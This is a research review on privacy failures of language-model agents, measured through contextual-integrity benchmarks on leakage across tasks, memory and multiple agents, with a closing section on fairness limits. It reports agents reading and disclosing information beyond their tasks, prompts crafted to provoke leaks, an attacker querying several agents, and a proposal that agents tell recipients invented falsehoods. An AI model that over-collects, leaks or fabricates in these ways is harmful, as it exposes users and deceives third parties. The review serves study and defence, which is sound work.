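Many researchers who test language models for privacy cite contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, checked nine such studies against Nissenbaum's four theses, which they call tenets, and found that none satisfied all four.

| Tenet | Studies that met it | What the others used |
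|---|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 of 9 | Leakage of sensitive data, data minimization or legal compliance |
| Appropriate flows follow the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 | Statutes, survey answers or general instructions to share little |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 of 9 | Three parameters in one study and none in the other |
| Norms need ethical assessment | 0 of 9 | Laws or majority opinion, taken as correct |

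Nissenbaum explicitly denies that privacy is data minimization, which means collecting or sharing no more than a task requires. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to treating laws as norms, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Survey answers are an imperfect substitute for norms as well, because people may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves public health.

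One reply to this criticism is that an incomplete measure can still be useful, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu largely agree. They say the earlier work is not obsolete, and that researchers may use parts of the framework to check compliance or gauge preferences if they don't claim to have measured contextual integrity.

The recruiting assistant example shows the limits of this reply. A data minimization rule would correctly block the original message about Ines, because the manager needs a new date but not the reason for it. But the rule would also block the message that Ines asked the assistant to send. Worse, it doesn't test whether the task itself is appropriate. If the manager asks which applicants are likely to take the most sick leave, the hospital appointment is highly relevant, so the rule would allow the assistant to pass it on.

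A filter for sensitive data can miss harmful disclosures. If the assistant asks Ines's current employer for a reference before she has agreed, it reveals that she is looking for another job. Few lists of sensitive data would include that fact, but she could lose her current job because of it. These measures work reasonably well when the task is legitimate and the norm is settled, but they don't help decide whether either condition holds.

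### Whether the agent is a recipient

The original message breaks a norm when the assistant sends it. Whether the assistant had already done something wrong by reading about the appointment depends partly on whether an agent counts as a recipient. Unlike a mail server, which only carries information between people, the assistant chooses which files to open and uses their contents to draw up a shortlist, so it seems closer to a recipient.

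In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents read beyond what their tasks required. They wrote 1,182 artificial cases and decided in advance which information each task needed. In one example, an agent that needs a single vital sign also retrieves the patient's national ID and home address. When a task concerned fields in a record, the agent could request only the relevant fields or all of them. No attacker was involved, so any excess resulted from the agent's own choices.

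The ten agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. They retrieved information they did not need in anywhere from 6.8% of cases (Llama 3.2 3B) to 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4). Agents that completed more tasks generally read more, and the Llama model's low figure is partly due to its failure to complete almost half of the tasks. However, GPT-5.1 completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and retrieved unnecessary information in only 20.6% of cases. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt reduced unnecessary retrieval only slightly.

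This is a measure of data minimization, so it shares the weaknesses described above. Still, excessive reading matters under contextual integrity if the agent is a recipient with a particular role. A human coordinator may read Ines's email to reschedule the interview, but should not open her file in the occupational health folder. The assistant should likewise count as a recipient whose access depends on its current role.

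This case is difficult because the assistant has several roles. It reads about the appointment as a coordinator and then screens applicants, a job that a careful employer might give to someone else. No information passes from one actor to another, so the change of role may not show up in the five parameters. Nissenbaum discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and says she is increasingly persuaded by it. She points out that one company can obtain another's data by buying the company, even where rules would have restricted a transfer between them. Agents that do several jobs within one organization are another reason to add the parameter.

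### Whose norms count

In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people to assess model responses in 90 privacy-sensitive scenarios. Participants often disagreed about the same response. Five language models judging the responses mostly agreed with one another, but each model's judgments correlated poorly with people's. Agreement between automated judges is therefore weak evidence that their judgments reflect a human norm.

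In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments to train agents on. They generated 1,350 scenarios in which an agent has read emails, files or stored memories and has to send a message. Annotators saw two possible messages, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. The dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people. In one scenario, an aid worker asked for an email telling a logistics officer which households needed extra rations. Claude Opus 4.7 included malnutrition notes from the medical screening, although the officer needed only names, family sizes and registration numbers.

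Pairs of annotators agreed on 78.4% of the labels for leaks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed on 75.8% of the labels for omissions, but kappa was only 0.12 because annotators rarely marked an omission and would often have agreed by chance. These figures may overstate how much people agree. A scenario entered the dataset only if three language models all agreed that at least one of the two messages leaked, which probably excluded many borderline cases.

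To train an agent, Tamber and colleagues had it write several messages for each scenario and rewarded the ones that a judge preferred. The judge was a language model with access to the annotators' labels and explanations for the two original messages. The table compares this method with two others for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model. A response can both leak and omit information, so the columns overlap.

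| Source of the reward | Leaks | Omits needed information | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Matching text against lists of required and restricted items | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| A model trained on the annotators' labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| A judge that reads the annotators' explanations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The list-matching reward is the kind of partial measure that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize. It did reduce leaks, but much of the reduction came from making the agent say less, including things the recipient needed. The judge with access to people's explanations reduced leaks further without this loss of needed information. This comparison calls for some caution because the list-matching method used different training data, and the judges that produced these figures were also given annotators' notes, which may favour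 an agent trained in a similar way. The small model still performed well below GPT-5.5, which neither leaked nor omitted information in 63.2% of cases, or 70.7% when its prompt stressed privacy.

Tamber and colleagues hold that human judgment helps to define privacy violations as well as label them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would presumably reply that the annotators supplied preferences, and that a norm must also serve the purposes of its context. This is a serious objection in hiring, because the annotators were English-speaking participants on an online platform who did not necessarily have experience of recruitment, and Nissenbaum thinks experts in a field are best placed to identify its norms. But experts would also need a good defence for a norm that most applicants found intrusive. Annotations like these are best treated as evidence about norms, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge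 that averaging them can hide reasonable disagreement.

### Auditing the norms a model has learned

A company that buys a recruiting assistant also gets whatever norms its model learned in training. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) proposes a way to identify these norms. It defines privacy bias as the appropriateness that a model assigns to an information flow, and the privacy bias delta as the difference between that value and the expected one. A privacy bias is not necessarily a fault, but a large delta may indicate a privacy violation.

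The auditors' main test uses a 2018 survey about smart-home devices. Each question describes a flow with all five parameters, such as a fitness tracker sending its owner's heart rate to the owner's doctor in an emergency. The model rates the flow on a scale from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable. Because rewording a question or reordering the options can change the answer, the auditors ask each question in several ways and keep only the ratings that are consistent enough.

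Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that GPT-4o-mini tended to accept flows in which a company would store the data indefinitely or use it for advertising, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to reject them. People in the original survey had rated those two conditions lowest, so GPT-4o-mini's answers look like the deviation that the measure should detect.

Compressing a model can also change its privacy judgments. In the 2024 version of the paper, two versions of the open model Tulu 2 strongly accepted a fitness tracker posting its owner's eating habits to social media if the privacy policy allowed it, while compressed copies of the same models strongly rejected this. A company that switched to a compressed model to save money might unintentionally change what its assistant treats as acceptable to share.

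The tested models are small and now old, but the method would work on newer ones. Two limits would remain. A delta requires an expected value, so an auditor still has to decide whose norms to use. The test also records a model's answers about a flow, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, poorly predict what an agent does when it carries out a task.

### Flows that no norm covers

The presumption in favour of established norms cannot be applied when no norm covers a flow. Nissenbaum points out that explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday flows, and that new technology creates flows that were previously impossible. For example, no coordinator ever read every message that anyone in a company had exchanged with an applicant and condensed them into a paragraph. Nissenbaum's later view is that an evaluator can describe the new flow with the five parameters and then consider interests, values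 and purposes, without first finding an older practice to compare it with.

That works for a committee reviewing a product, but an agent can't hold a review before each email. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule called information sufficiency, which says the agent should write a reply that achieves the user's goal while revealing as little private information as possible. The agent can leave the private fact out or replace it with something vaguer. The paper adds a third option, pseudonymization, which replaces the fact with a plausible falsehood. For example, an employee who needs time off for a job interview might tell a manager that it's for a training session.

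They tested these strategies on seven models in 792 scenarios. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the private facts. Leakage was 1 for an exact guess, 0.5 for the right category and 0 otherwise. The combined score is

(1 − leakage) × usefulness

where usefulness depends equally on whether the reply achieved the user's goal and whether it satisfied the recipient. The leakage column below averages the results for the seven models.

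| Strategy | Leakage | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 6.2 points | 0.694 |
| Leave the fact out | 0.16 | 8.3 points | 0.730 |
| Make it vaguer | 0.24 | 11.8 points | 0.664 |
| Replace it with a falsehood | 0.22 | 3.9 points | 0.764 |

The follow-up questions are the most useful part of the experiment because they show that vague replies are less safe than a test of single messages would suggest. Vague replies sounded evasive and prompted more questions, and the agents then revealed more information.

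The combined score overstates the case for falsehoods. On all seven models, leaving the fact out leaked less than giving a falsehood. Falsehoods had the higher combined score because they were more useful, but part of that usefulness was the recipient's satisfaction with an explanation they did not know was false.

Xiao and colleagues reply that this is disclosure management and not deception, because the manager learns everything needed to plan for the absence. They compare it to telling a manager about a "personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. But a therapy session is a personal appointment, so that answer is vague but true. They also limit the strategy to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings. Their own worked example goes beyond facts about the user. A user's partner asks about a colleague who was disciplined for sharing confidential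 information, and the agent replies that the partner has mixed up the names, then blames an invented employee for an invented incident.

By Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's standard, information sufficiency is still data minimization, since it aims to reveal as little as possible without considering what the recipient is entitled to know. Nissenbaum's three levels suggest a narrower rule. Few people would object to a false excuse that protects someone fleeing an abusive partner. In hiring, however, employers and applicants need to be able to believe each other, and applicants would suffer if employers began to assume that applicants' assistants made things up. If Ines had her own assistant, it could write that she was unavailable on Tuesday without giving a reason. If the company pressed for one, the assistant should ask Ines what to say before inventing it.

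## How disclosures add up across tasks, sessions and applications

To keep Ines's hospital appointment private, an assistant has to leave it out of every message it sends to managers, colleagues and other software. An assistant can therefore score well on a test that grades each message separately and still reveal a great deal over a year.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose that each run has a probability p of disclosing a particular fact and that the runs are independent. The probability of at least one disclosure in n runs is then

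1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per run, the chance over 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per run | 10 runs | 40 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk of a disclosure over 100 runs down to 1%, a company needs a risk per run of about 0.01%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test runs without a single disclosure.

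Real runs are not independent, because they share a model, a memory and often the wording of the request. Two assistants can each disclose 1% of a user's facts in an average run but differ widely in how much they disclose over many runs. After 100 runs, an assistant that picks facts at random each time has disclosed about 63% of them, while one that always discloses the same facts has still disclosed only 1%. Testing each assistant once would not reveal this difference. If facts differ only in how likely they are to be disclosed, the formula for independent runs, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives an upper limit on the share disclosed after n runs, where p is the average rate per run.

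The total can also exceed that figure, because the chance per run may rise as an assistant accumulates material. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, since the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and tested the agent on the same 40 requests with each copy. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

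The tests used a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office. Memory systems that searched the whole history reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. In a typical failure, an assistant copies its stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment into a reply to another diabetic patient. The 40 requests came from a pool that had already caused violations in a pilot run, so these rates do not represent ordinary use. A random sample of requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

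### One user and many tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests models across one person's whole history of use. It has ten invented users, each with about 147 facts in memory about matters such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. For each user, a model writes messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease. A fact that is essential in one message may be out of place in another.

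The test has two measures. For each fact a, let T(a) be the set of tasks in which the model should withhold it, and let R(a, t, i) be 1 if the i-th message written for task t reveals it and 0 otherwise. Then

Violation@n = average over facts a of the maximum of R(a, t, i), over all t in T(a) and all i from 1 to n

A fact counts as violated if it appears even once where it shouldn't. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that a message includes, averaged over tasks. Evaluating a model requires both scores, because a model could avoid all violations by revealing nothing or achieve perfect completeness by revealing everything.

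With one message per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five messages per task, they reached 25.1%, meaning that about a quarter of the facts had gone to someone who should not have had them. If leaks were independent, 40 tasks at 0.1% each would give only about 4%, which suggests that some later tasks were much more prone to leaks than the first. Five independent repetitions at 9.6% would give about 40%, which suggests that the same facts tended to leak again. Even so, repeating identical prompts exposed many new facts.

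| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Further tasks or runs can raise the violation score but never lower it, because it records whether a fact ever leaked. Completeness is an average, so it can rise or fall. A violation score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of tasks and runs it covers.

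Some messages disclosed facts that were clearly irrelevant to the recipient. One told a landlord that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and another told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. More often, the model shared too much about a relevant subject. In letters to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but over five runs it also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones.

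Prompts that emphasized privacy more reduced GPT-5's violations only by making it also leave out necessary facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before writing, by contrast, reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. When Mireshghallah and colleagues held the number of necessary facts constant and kept adding inappropriate ones, violations rose steadily. A user who tells an assistant more over the years therefore takes a greater risk with each message.

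These scores probably miss some leaks, because the automated judge counted a fact only if the message stated it in full. The model also had no tools. It received every memory in its prompt and wrote one message, so it never had to choose what to look up.

### Agents that work across applications

AgentCIScope (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 tool-using agents on 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack, a calendar and WhatsApp. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. A task counted as a leak if at least one protected item reached someone who should not have received it.

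In a single run, the agents leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks, although every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks. The table shows six of the agents. Its last column applies the formula for independent runs to each agent's leakage rate in the first run.

| Agent | Leaked in first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs | Prediction if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
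| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |

Across all 12 agents, four further runs raised the share of tasks on which an agent leaked at least once by between 3.7 and 19.3 percentage points. The actual totals are well below the predictions because agents leak on some tasks nearly every time and on others hardly ever. Still, a single run of Claude Sonnet 5 would have missed more than a quarter of the tasks on which it eventually leaked. The framework also affects the results. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

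Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. Averaged over the 12, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Agents seem to recognize conventionally sensitive information and treat everything else as ordinary material for a helpful message. This protects Ines poorly, because her appointment may be in the calendar as an ordinary booking.

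In one task that closely resembles her case, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to send an engineering manager an update on the candidates. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, reads the files and includes a note from a background check saying that one applicant disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is entitled to know the applicant's status and qualifications but not his criminal record.

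The instruction for that task asked for the source's own wording on anything affecting a candidate's standing, phrasing the researchers had chosen to provoke a leak. They rewrote ordinary requests using ten such techniques, such as asking for a self-contained document or for concrete named examples, but never asked for protected information directly. They then tried each task on another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, and kept only the tasks on which it leaked. The results therefore compare agents on tasks written and selected to provoke leaks, and don't estimate the share of a company's own tasks that would leak.

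Both studies obtained their labels in much the same way. A model judged each fact while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy: one who distrusts organizations, one who weighs costs against benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. The researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. This avoids penalizing a model for a disclosure many people would accept, but it removes the hard cases. In the test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, more than a third of the facts in a typical task went unscored. GPT-5 supplied the labels in that test, which may have helped its own score.

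Agreement among three attitudes played by one model doesn't establish a norm in the sense that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu require, because the attitudes don't come from three people. Guo and colleagues did add a check against the text of privacy laws and policies. They also had a person review 50 tasks, and the reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the labels for protected items. Some disagreements concerned preferences. The reviewer thought it reasonable to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences so that they could give better service. The figure of 84.7% for preferences may therefore include some disclosures that the guest would have welcomed.

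### Secrets that nobody stated

All these tests check whether a message contains facts from a list, so they miss information that nobody wrote down but a reader can infer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that language models could make such inferences cheaply. In its best-known example, someone on a forum complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

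In one study, researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight traits, including age, income, location and place of birth. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The researchers had labelled the profiles by reading them closely, so accuracy here means agreement with a careful human reader. Tools that strip out personal information did not prevent the inferences, because models also drew on regional slang and other indirect clues.

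A few such traits can identify a person. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work finding that location, sex and date of birth can single out about half of the US population. Anyone who uses such traits to link a pseudonymous profile to a name also learns whatever else the person wrote under the pseudonym.

Persistent memory allows similar inferences from things a user has said months apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the code of the programme they booked, and in a third the agent sees a public directory in which that code stands for counselling at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling there on that date, though no single session does. When the user later asks for a packing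 list, the agent may mention the counselling.

Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. Each has four or five sessions that together connect a person with a sensitive service, a place and a date. Three models checked that no single session was enough to make the connection, and at least two of them had to recover it from the full history. The researchers then fed the sessions to six memory systems in order and set an ordinary task that did not require the connection. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers in the main experiment. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the whole connection.

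The memory systems led to disclosure in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model received the full history. This may not mean that memory systems protect privacy, because the model completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of tasks with a memory system and 18.1% with the full history. Completion rates were low partly because of oversharing, since some tasks also required leaving out unrelated personal details. But an agent that did what users wanted more often might disclose more or less. Disclosure also varied by model. Across seven models with up to 31 billion parameters, disclosure through the memory systems ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, with no consistent relation to task completion.

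Some systems disclosed less because they had lost the information. LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, supplied the service, place and date together in only 60.2% of trials, while A-Mem, which had the highest rate, supplied them every time. Memory could also increase disclosure. Of the 40 cases disclosed with A-Mem, 15 were not disclosed when the model read the original conversations.

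Disclosure depends on which records a model can connect as well as on what it can see. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that linked one record to another. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A filter that inspects memories one at a time would find the same sensitive words before and after this change.

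The researchers also compared several remedies. These are the results for A-Mem:

| Remedy | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Replace linking names and identifiers | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Mask personal details in the memories | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Supply only one memory | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Have a second model edit the answer | 0.0% | 27.8% |

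Editing the answer looks best, but the second model had information about what each task permitted. For the recruiting assistant, someone would first have to work out what each task permits. Most of the gain in completed tasks also came from those that required leaving out personal details. Replacing the links made refusals more common and answers less helpful on tasks that needed the content of the memories.

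### Agents that each hold a part

Different agents may also hold different pieces of a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one company agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test although he has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he is probably worried about his heart, which no agent had on record.

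Patil and colleagues tested 119 scenarios in which a questioner sought either a sensitive conclusion or a harmless one. In the sensitive scenarios, the questioner was an attacker, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask. They wanted to approximate the worst case, so the results don't show how often agents that are merely cooperating would discover a secret by accident.

When each agent reasoned only from its own data, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped the attacker in 34.1% of the sensitive scenarios, and those on GPT-5 in 70.5%. One defence had each agent estimate what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. With Gemini, this stopped 96.6% of the attacks, but the share of harmless requests that succeeded fell from 65.9% to 52.9%. A second defence had the agents pool their records of earlier questions and answers and vote, and any one of them could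 block a reply. This stopped 89.9% of the attacks, while 69.7% of the harmless requests succeeded.

Pooling works because no agent can detect a dangerous combination from its own part of the conversation. But it also gives every agent the answers that the others have released, so the pieces are now together inside the company's own systems. If one agent serves a manager who should not know about John's purchases, pooling gives that manager a new way to learn about them. A separate monitor that receives the questions and answers but sends nothing to anyone would avoid this, provided the company strictly limits access to it.

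### Training a model to withhold

Since instructions alone do little, developers can try to train better judgment into the model. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a method called SelfCI, which starts from an ideal resembling differential privacy. Let A be the information that a task T needs and D the information that is out of place in it. An ideal model π would give every answer the same probability whether or not it had seen D:

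π(answer | A, D, T) = π(answer | A, T)

This requirement covers only information that is inappropriate for the task, so the model can still use everything else. Differential privacy, by contrast, applies regardless of what a record contains.

Training directly towards this ideal made the model withhold too much. SelfCI instead has the model write out why each item belongs in the message or doesn't. The same model then acts as two teachers, one that has read the reasons for sharing and one that has read the reasons for withholding. Training pulls the model's choice of each next word towards both:

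λ · KL(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π_withhold)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the balance between the teachers. When λ is one half, the target is proportional to the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities. A word therefore gets a low target probability if either teacher gives it a very low probability, however high the other teacher's probability is.

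On the CIMemories test, the untrained version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had violated about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks with five runs each. Reinforcement learning with a single combined score reduced this to about 21%, and SelfCI kept it below 5%. This is good evidence that training can slow the accumulation of leaks. The violation score doesn't measure whether the messages were still useful, but on SelfCI's own test set the model included the necessary information almost as often as before training (64.1% of the time, compared with 65.8%).

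The improvement was much smaller on PrivacyLens, an older benchmark in which agents use tools, where training reduced the same model's leak rate from 56.6% to 47.1%. The training examples were synthetic and came with lists of what the model could share, whereas real requests have no such lists. *It Takes Two* also evaluates only final answers, so a model might still put Ines's appointment into a search query or a new memory. Later fine-tuning can weaken what the model has learned. A model trained to withhold listed facts may not notice a secret that is revealed only by combining facts. When Yang and colleagues used MemJoin to test a model from the earlier reinforcement learning work, it disclosed less than the original model but still disclosed some information it should have withheld, and it completed fewer of the tasks that depended on content.

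### Limiting which memories reach an audience

A stricter remedy keeps unsuitable memories away from the model altogether. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes to store with each memory m the audience that was present when the agent recorded it, Aud(m). For a conversation C with the current viewers V(C), the memory may enter the prompt only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

The system admits a memory only if everyone now in the conversation was in its original audience. If the system can't tell who is present, it admits only public memories. When Ines writes to the recruiting coordinator about her appointment, the audience is Ines and the coordinator. The manager who asks about Ines a year later was not in that audience, so the model answering the manager is never given that memory and can't reveal the appointment, however often the manager asks.

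In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden memory reached the prompt. Liu points out that this result follows from the rule and does not measure how sophisticated an attack the rule could withstand. The scenarios test whether the software applies the rule correctly, and the guarantee assumes that the messaging system identifies the participants correctly. Within those limits, the chance of a forbidden memory reaching the prompt remains zero even over 100 runs, whereas even a well-trained model has some small chance of disclosing information on each run.

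The rule also covers many cases where private memories are combined. It only lets viewers see private memories they have already had access to, so combining these can reveal only what the viewer might have worked out alone. Summaries are harder because one summary may draw on conversations with different people. When Liu's system can't check the parts of a summary, it withholds the summary from everyone except the agent's owner.

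But the rule also blocks many appropriate disclosures. The colleague who arranges support for applicants with medical needs was not part of the original exchange, so the assistant could not mention Ines's appointment to them even if they needed to know. If Ines had told two managers separately, the assistant could not mention the appointment in a conversation with both. Liu accepts this overblocking because any exception would require the system to interpret the content of the memories.

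The rule can also be too permissive, because it considers only the audience, which is one part of a context. If the coordinator who moved the interview later asks the same assistant to rank the applicants, the audience has not grown, so the rule still allows the appointment in the prompt, even though it should not be used for ranking. The owner can see everything, so the rule can protect Ines from any of a company's managers only if the company treats them as separate participants.

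The audience rule also has a gap when an assistant writes messages to outsiders. In the CIMemories tasks, a user privately asks for a letter to a landlord or a bank. The user is the only viewer of that conversation, so the rule admits every memory. Counting the landlord as a viewer would stop the leaks, but it would also exclude every private fact the landlord had not already heard, including those the letter is meant to convey. Somebody still has to decide which new facts the recipient needs, and a trained model is the more promising tool for that. The audience rule is the better default for conversations with known participants, where most of what an assistant remembers about other people should not appear.

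A more general approach, information-flow control, labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the system copies and combines the data, and applies a policy that restricts where data with that label may go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy mechanisms for agents, found this to be the only one that covers both inferences across sessions and combinations of harmless answers. The survey found no benchmark that tests an agent across its databases, documents, tools and memory under a single privacy policy, so the evidence for any such remedy remains piecemeal. A label on Ines's email could stay attached to the appointment in next year's summary and keep the wrong manager from seeing it. Labels would not help the forum user whose remark about a hook turn revealed a city, because nobody would have thought to label the remark.

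## Whether a general-purpose model can satisfy a standard fairness definition

A model that can infer that a forum user is in Melbourne from a remark about a hook turn can also infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity from a CV. Hiding the protected trait from the model, the simplest way to try to make it fair, therefore doesn't work. Anthis and colleagues argue that the other classical approaches also fail for general-purpose language models. In their view, such a model cannot satisfy even one nontrivial fairness measure across all its uses, even with better data or tests.

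Their argument has five premises:

1. A classical guarantee of fairness needs at least one of four things: a model that does not know the protected trait, a defined population, a measure of similarity between people, or a causal model.
2. Nobody can keep protected traits from a model trained on free text.
3. A general-purpose model has no defined population.
4. The right similarity measure and the right causal model change with the task.
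5. Developers can't solve these problems by removing every protected trait from the model, because some tasks need those traits.

It follows that no general-purpose model can come with a classical guarantee of fairness for all its uses.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop this case mathematically, and that the result of a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They support the third premise with a theorem from another paper and argue the rest informally. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

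### Hiding the protected trait

When married couples found that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. A lender can try to make that true by deleting the gender column from its data, but free text has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Text can also hint at a trait without naming it. For instance, first-person pronouns are more common in groups of lower social status.

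*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested unawareness on job applications without names. The researchers generated 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in the applicant's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Eighteen models then guessed each applicant's ethnicity and gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, could infer ethnicity from languages alone. To infer gender, it combined several weak clues, and its score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four kinds of detail.

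The details also affected decisions. When models compared each version with the same CV without the extra details, the success rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Details associated with Chinese men usually did best, and those associated with Indian applicants did worst. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so these figures don't estimate discrimination in real hiring. Membership of a robotics club may also be evidence of an applicant's skills. But when only the stated language differed, and the job required no particular language, all four models tested still chose the Chinese version most often.

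The second premise is therefore sound, but it matters less than it may seem. Human volunteers in the same study also identified gender and ethnicity almost perfectly, so a human recruiter is no more unaware of these traits than a model is. Leaving out a protected attribute can also create unfairness, as the example of the red cars showed. An employer loses little by giving up unawareness if it can test whether the screener's decisions depend on the trait.

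### Fairness in every population

Group fairness definitions compare rates between groups within a population. A tool that predicts reoffending usually serves one jurisdiction, where its developers can compare error rates between groups. A general-purpose model is trained on text rather than on a list of people with recorded traits and outcomes, and its users may apply it to any population.

The theorem that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021). It concerns a regulator who converts data about people into a cleaned-up form, called a representation, and lets others train classifiers on it. The regulator wants to guarantee that every classifier built on the representation is fair, whatever the task and even if its builder wants to discriminate.

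No useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. If a classifier does not give everyone the same answer, some members of one group must receive one answer while some members of the other group receive the opposite answer. In a population made up of only these people, the classifier selects everyone from one group and nobody from the other. For example, a rule that shortlists anyone with at least five years' experience violates parity completely if everyone in group 1 has six years and everyone in group 2 has two.

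Lechner and colleagues show that equalized odds can fail even when the population stays the same and only the task changes. Suppose two tasks have correct answers that differ but are not exact opposites, and at least one task has unequal base rates across groups. Then no representation can both allow a perfectly accurate classifier for each task and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

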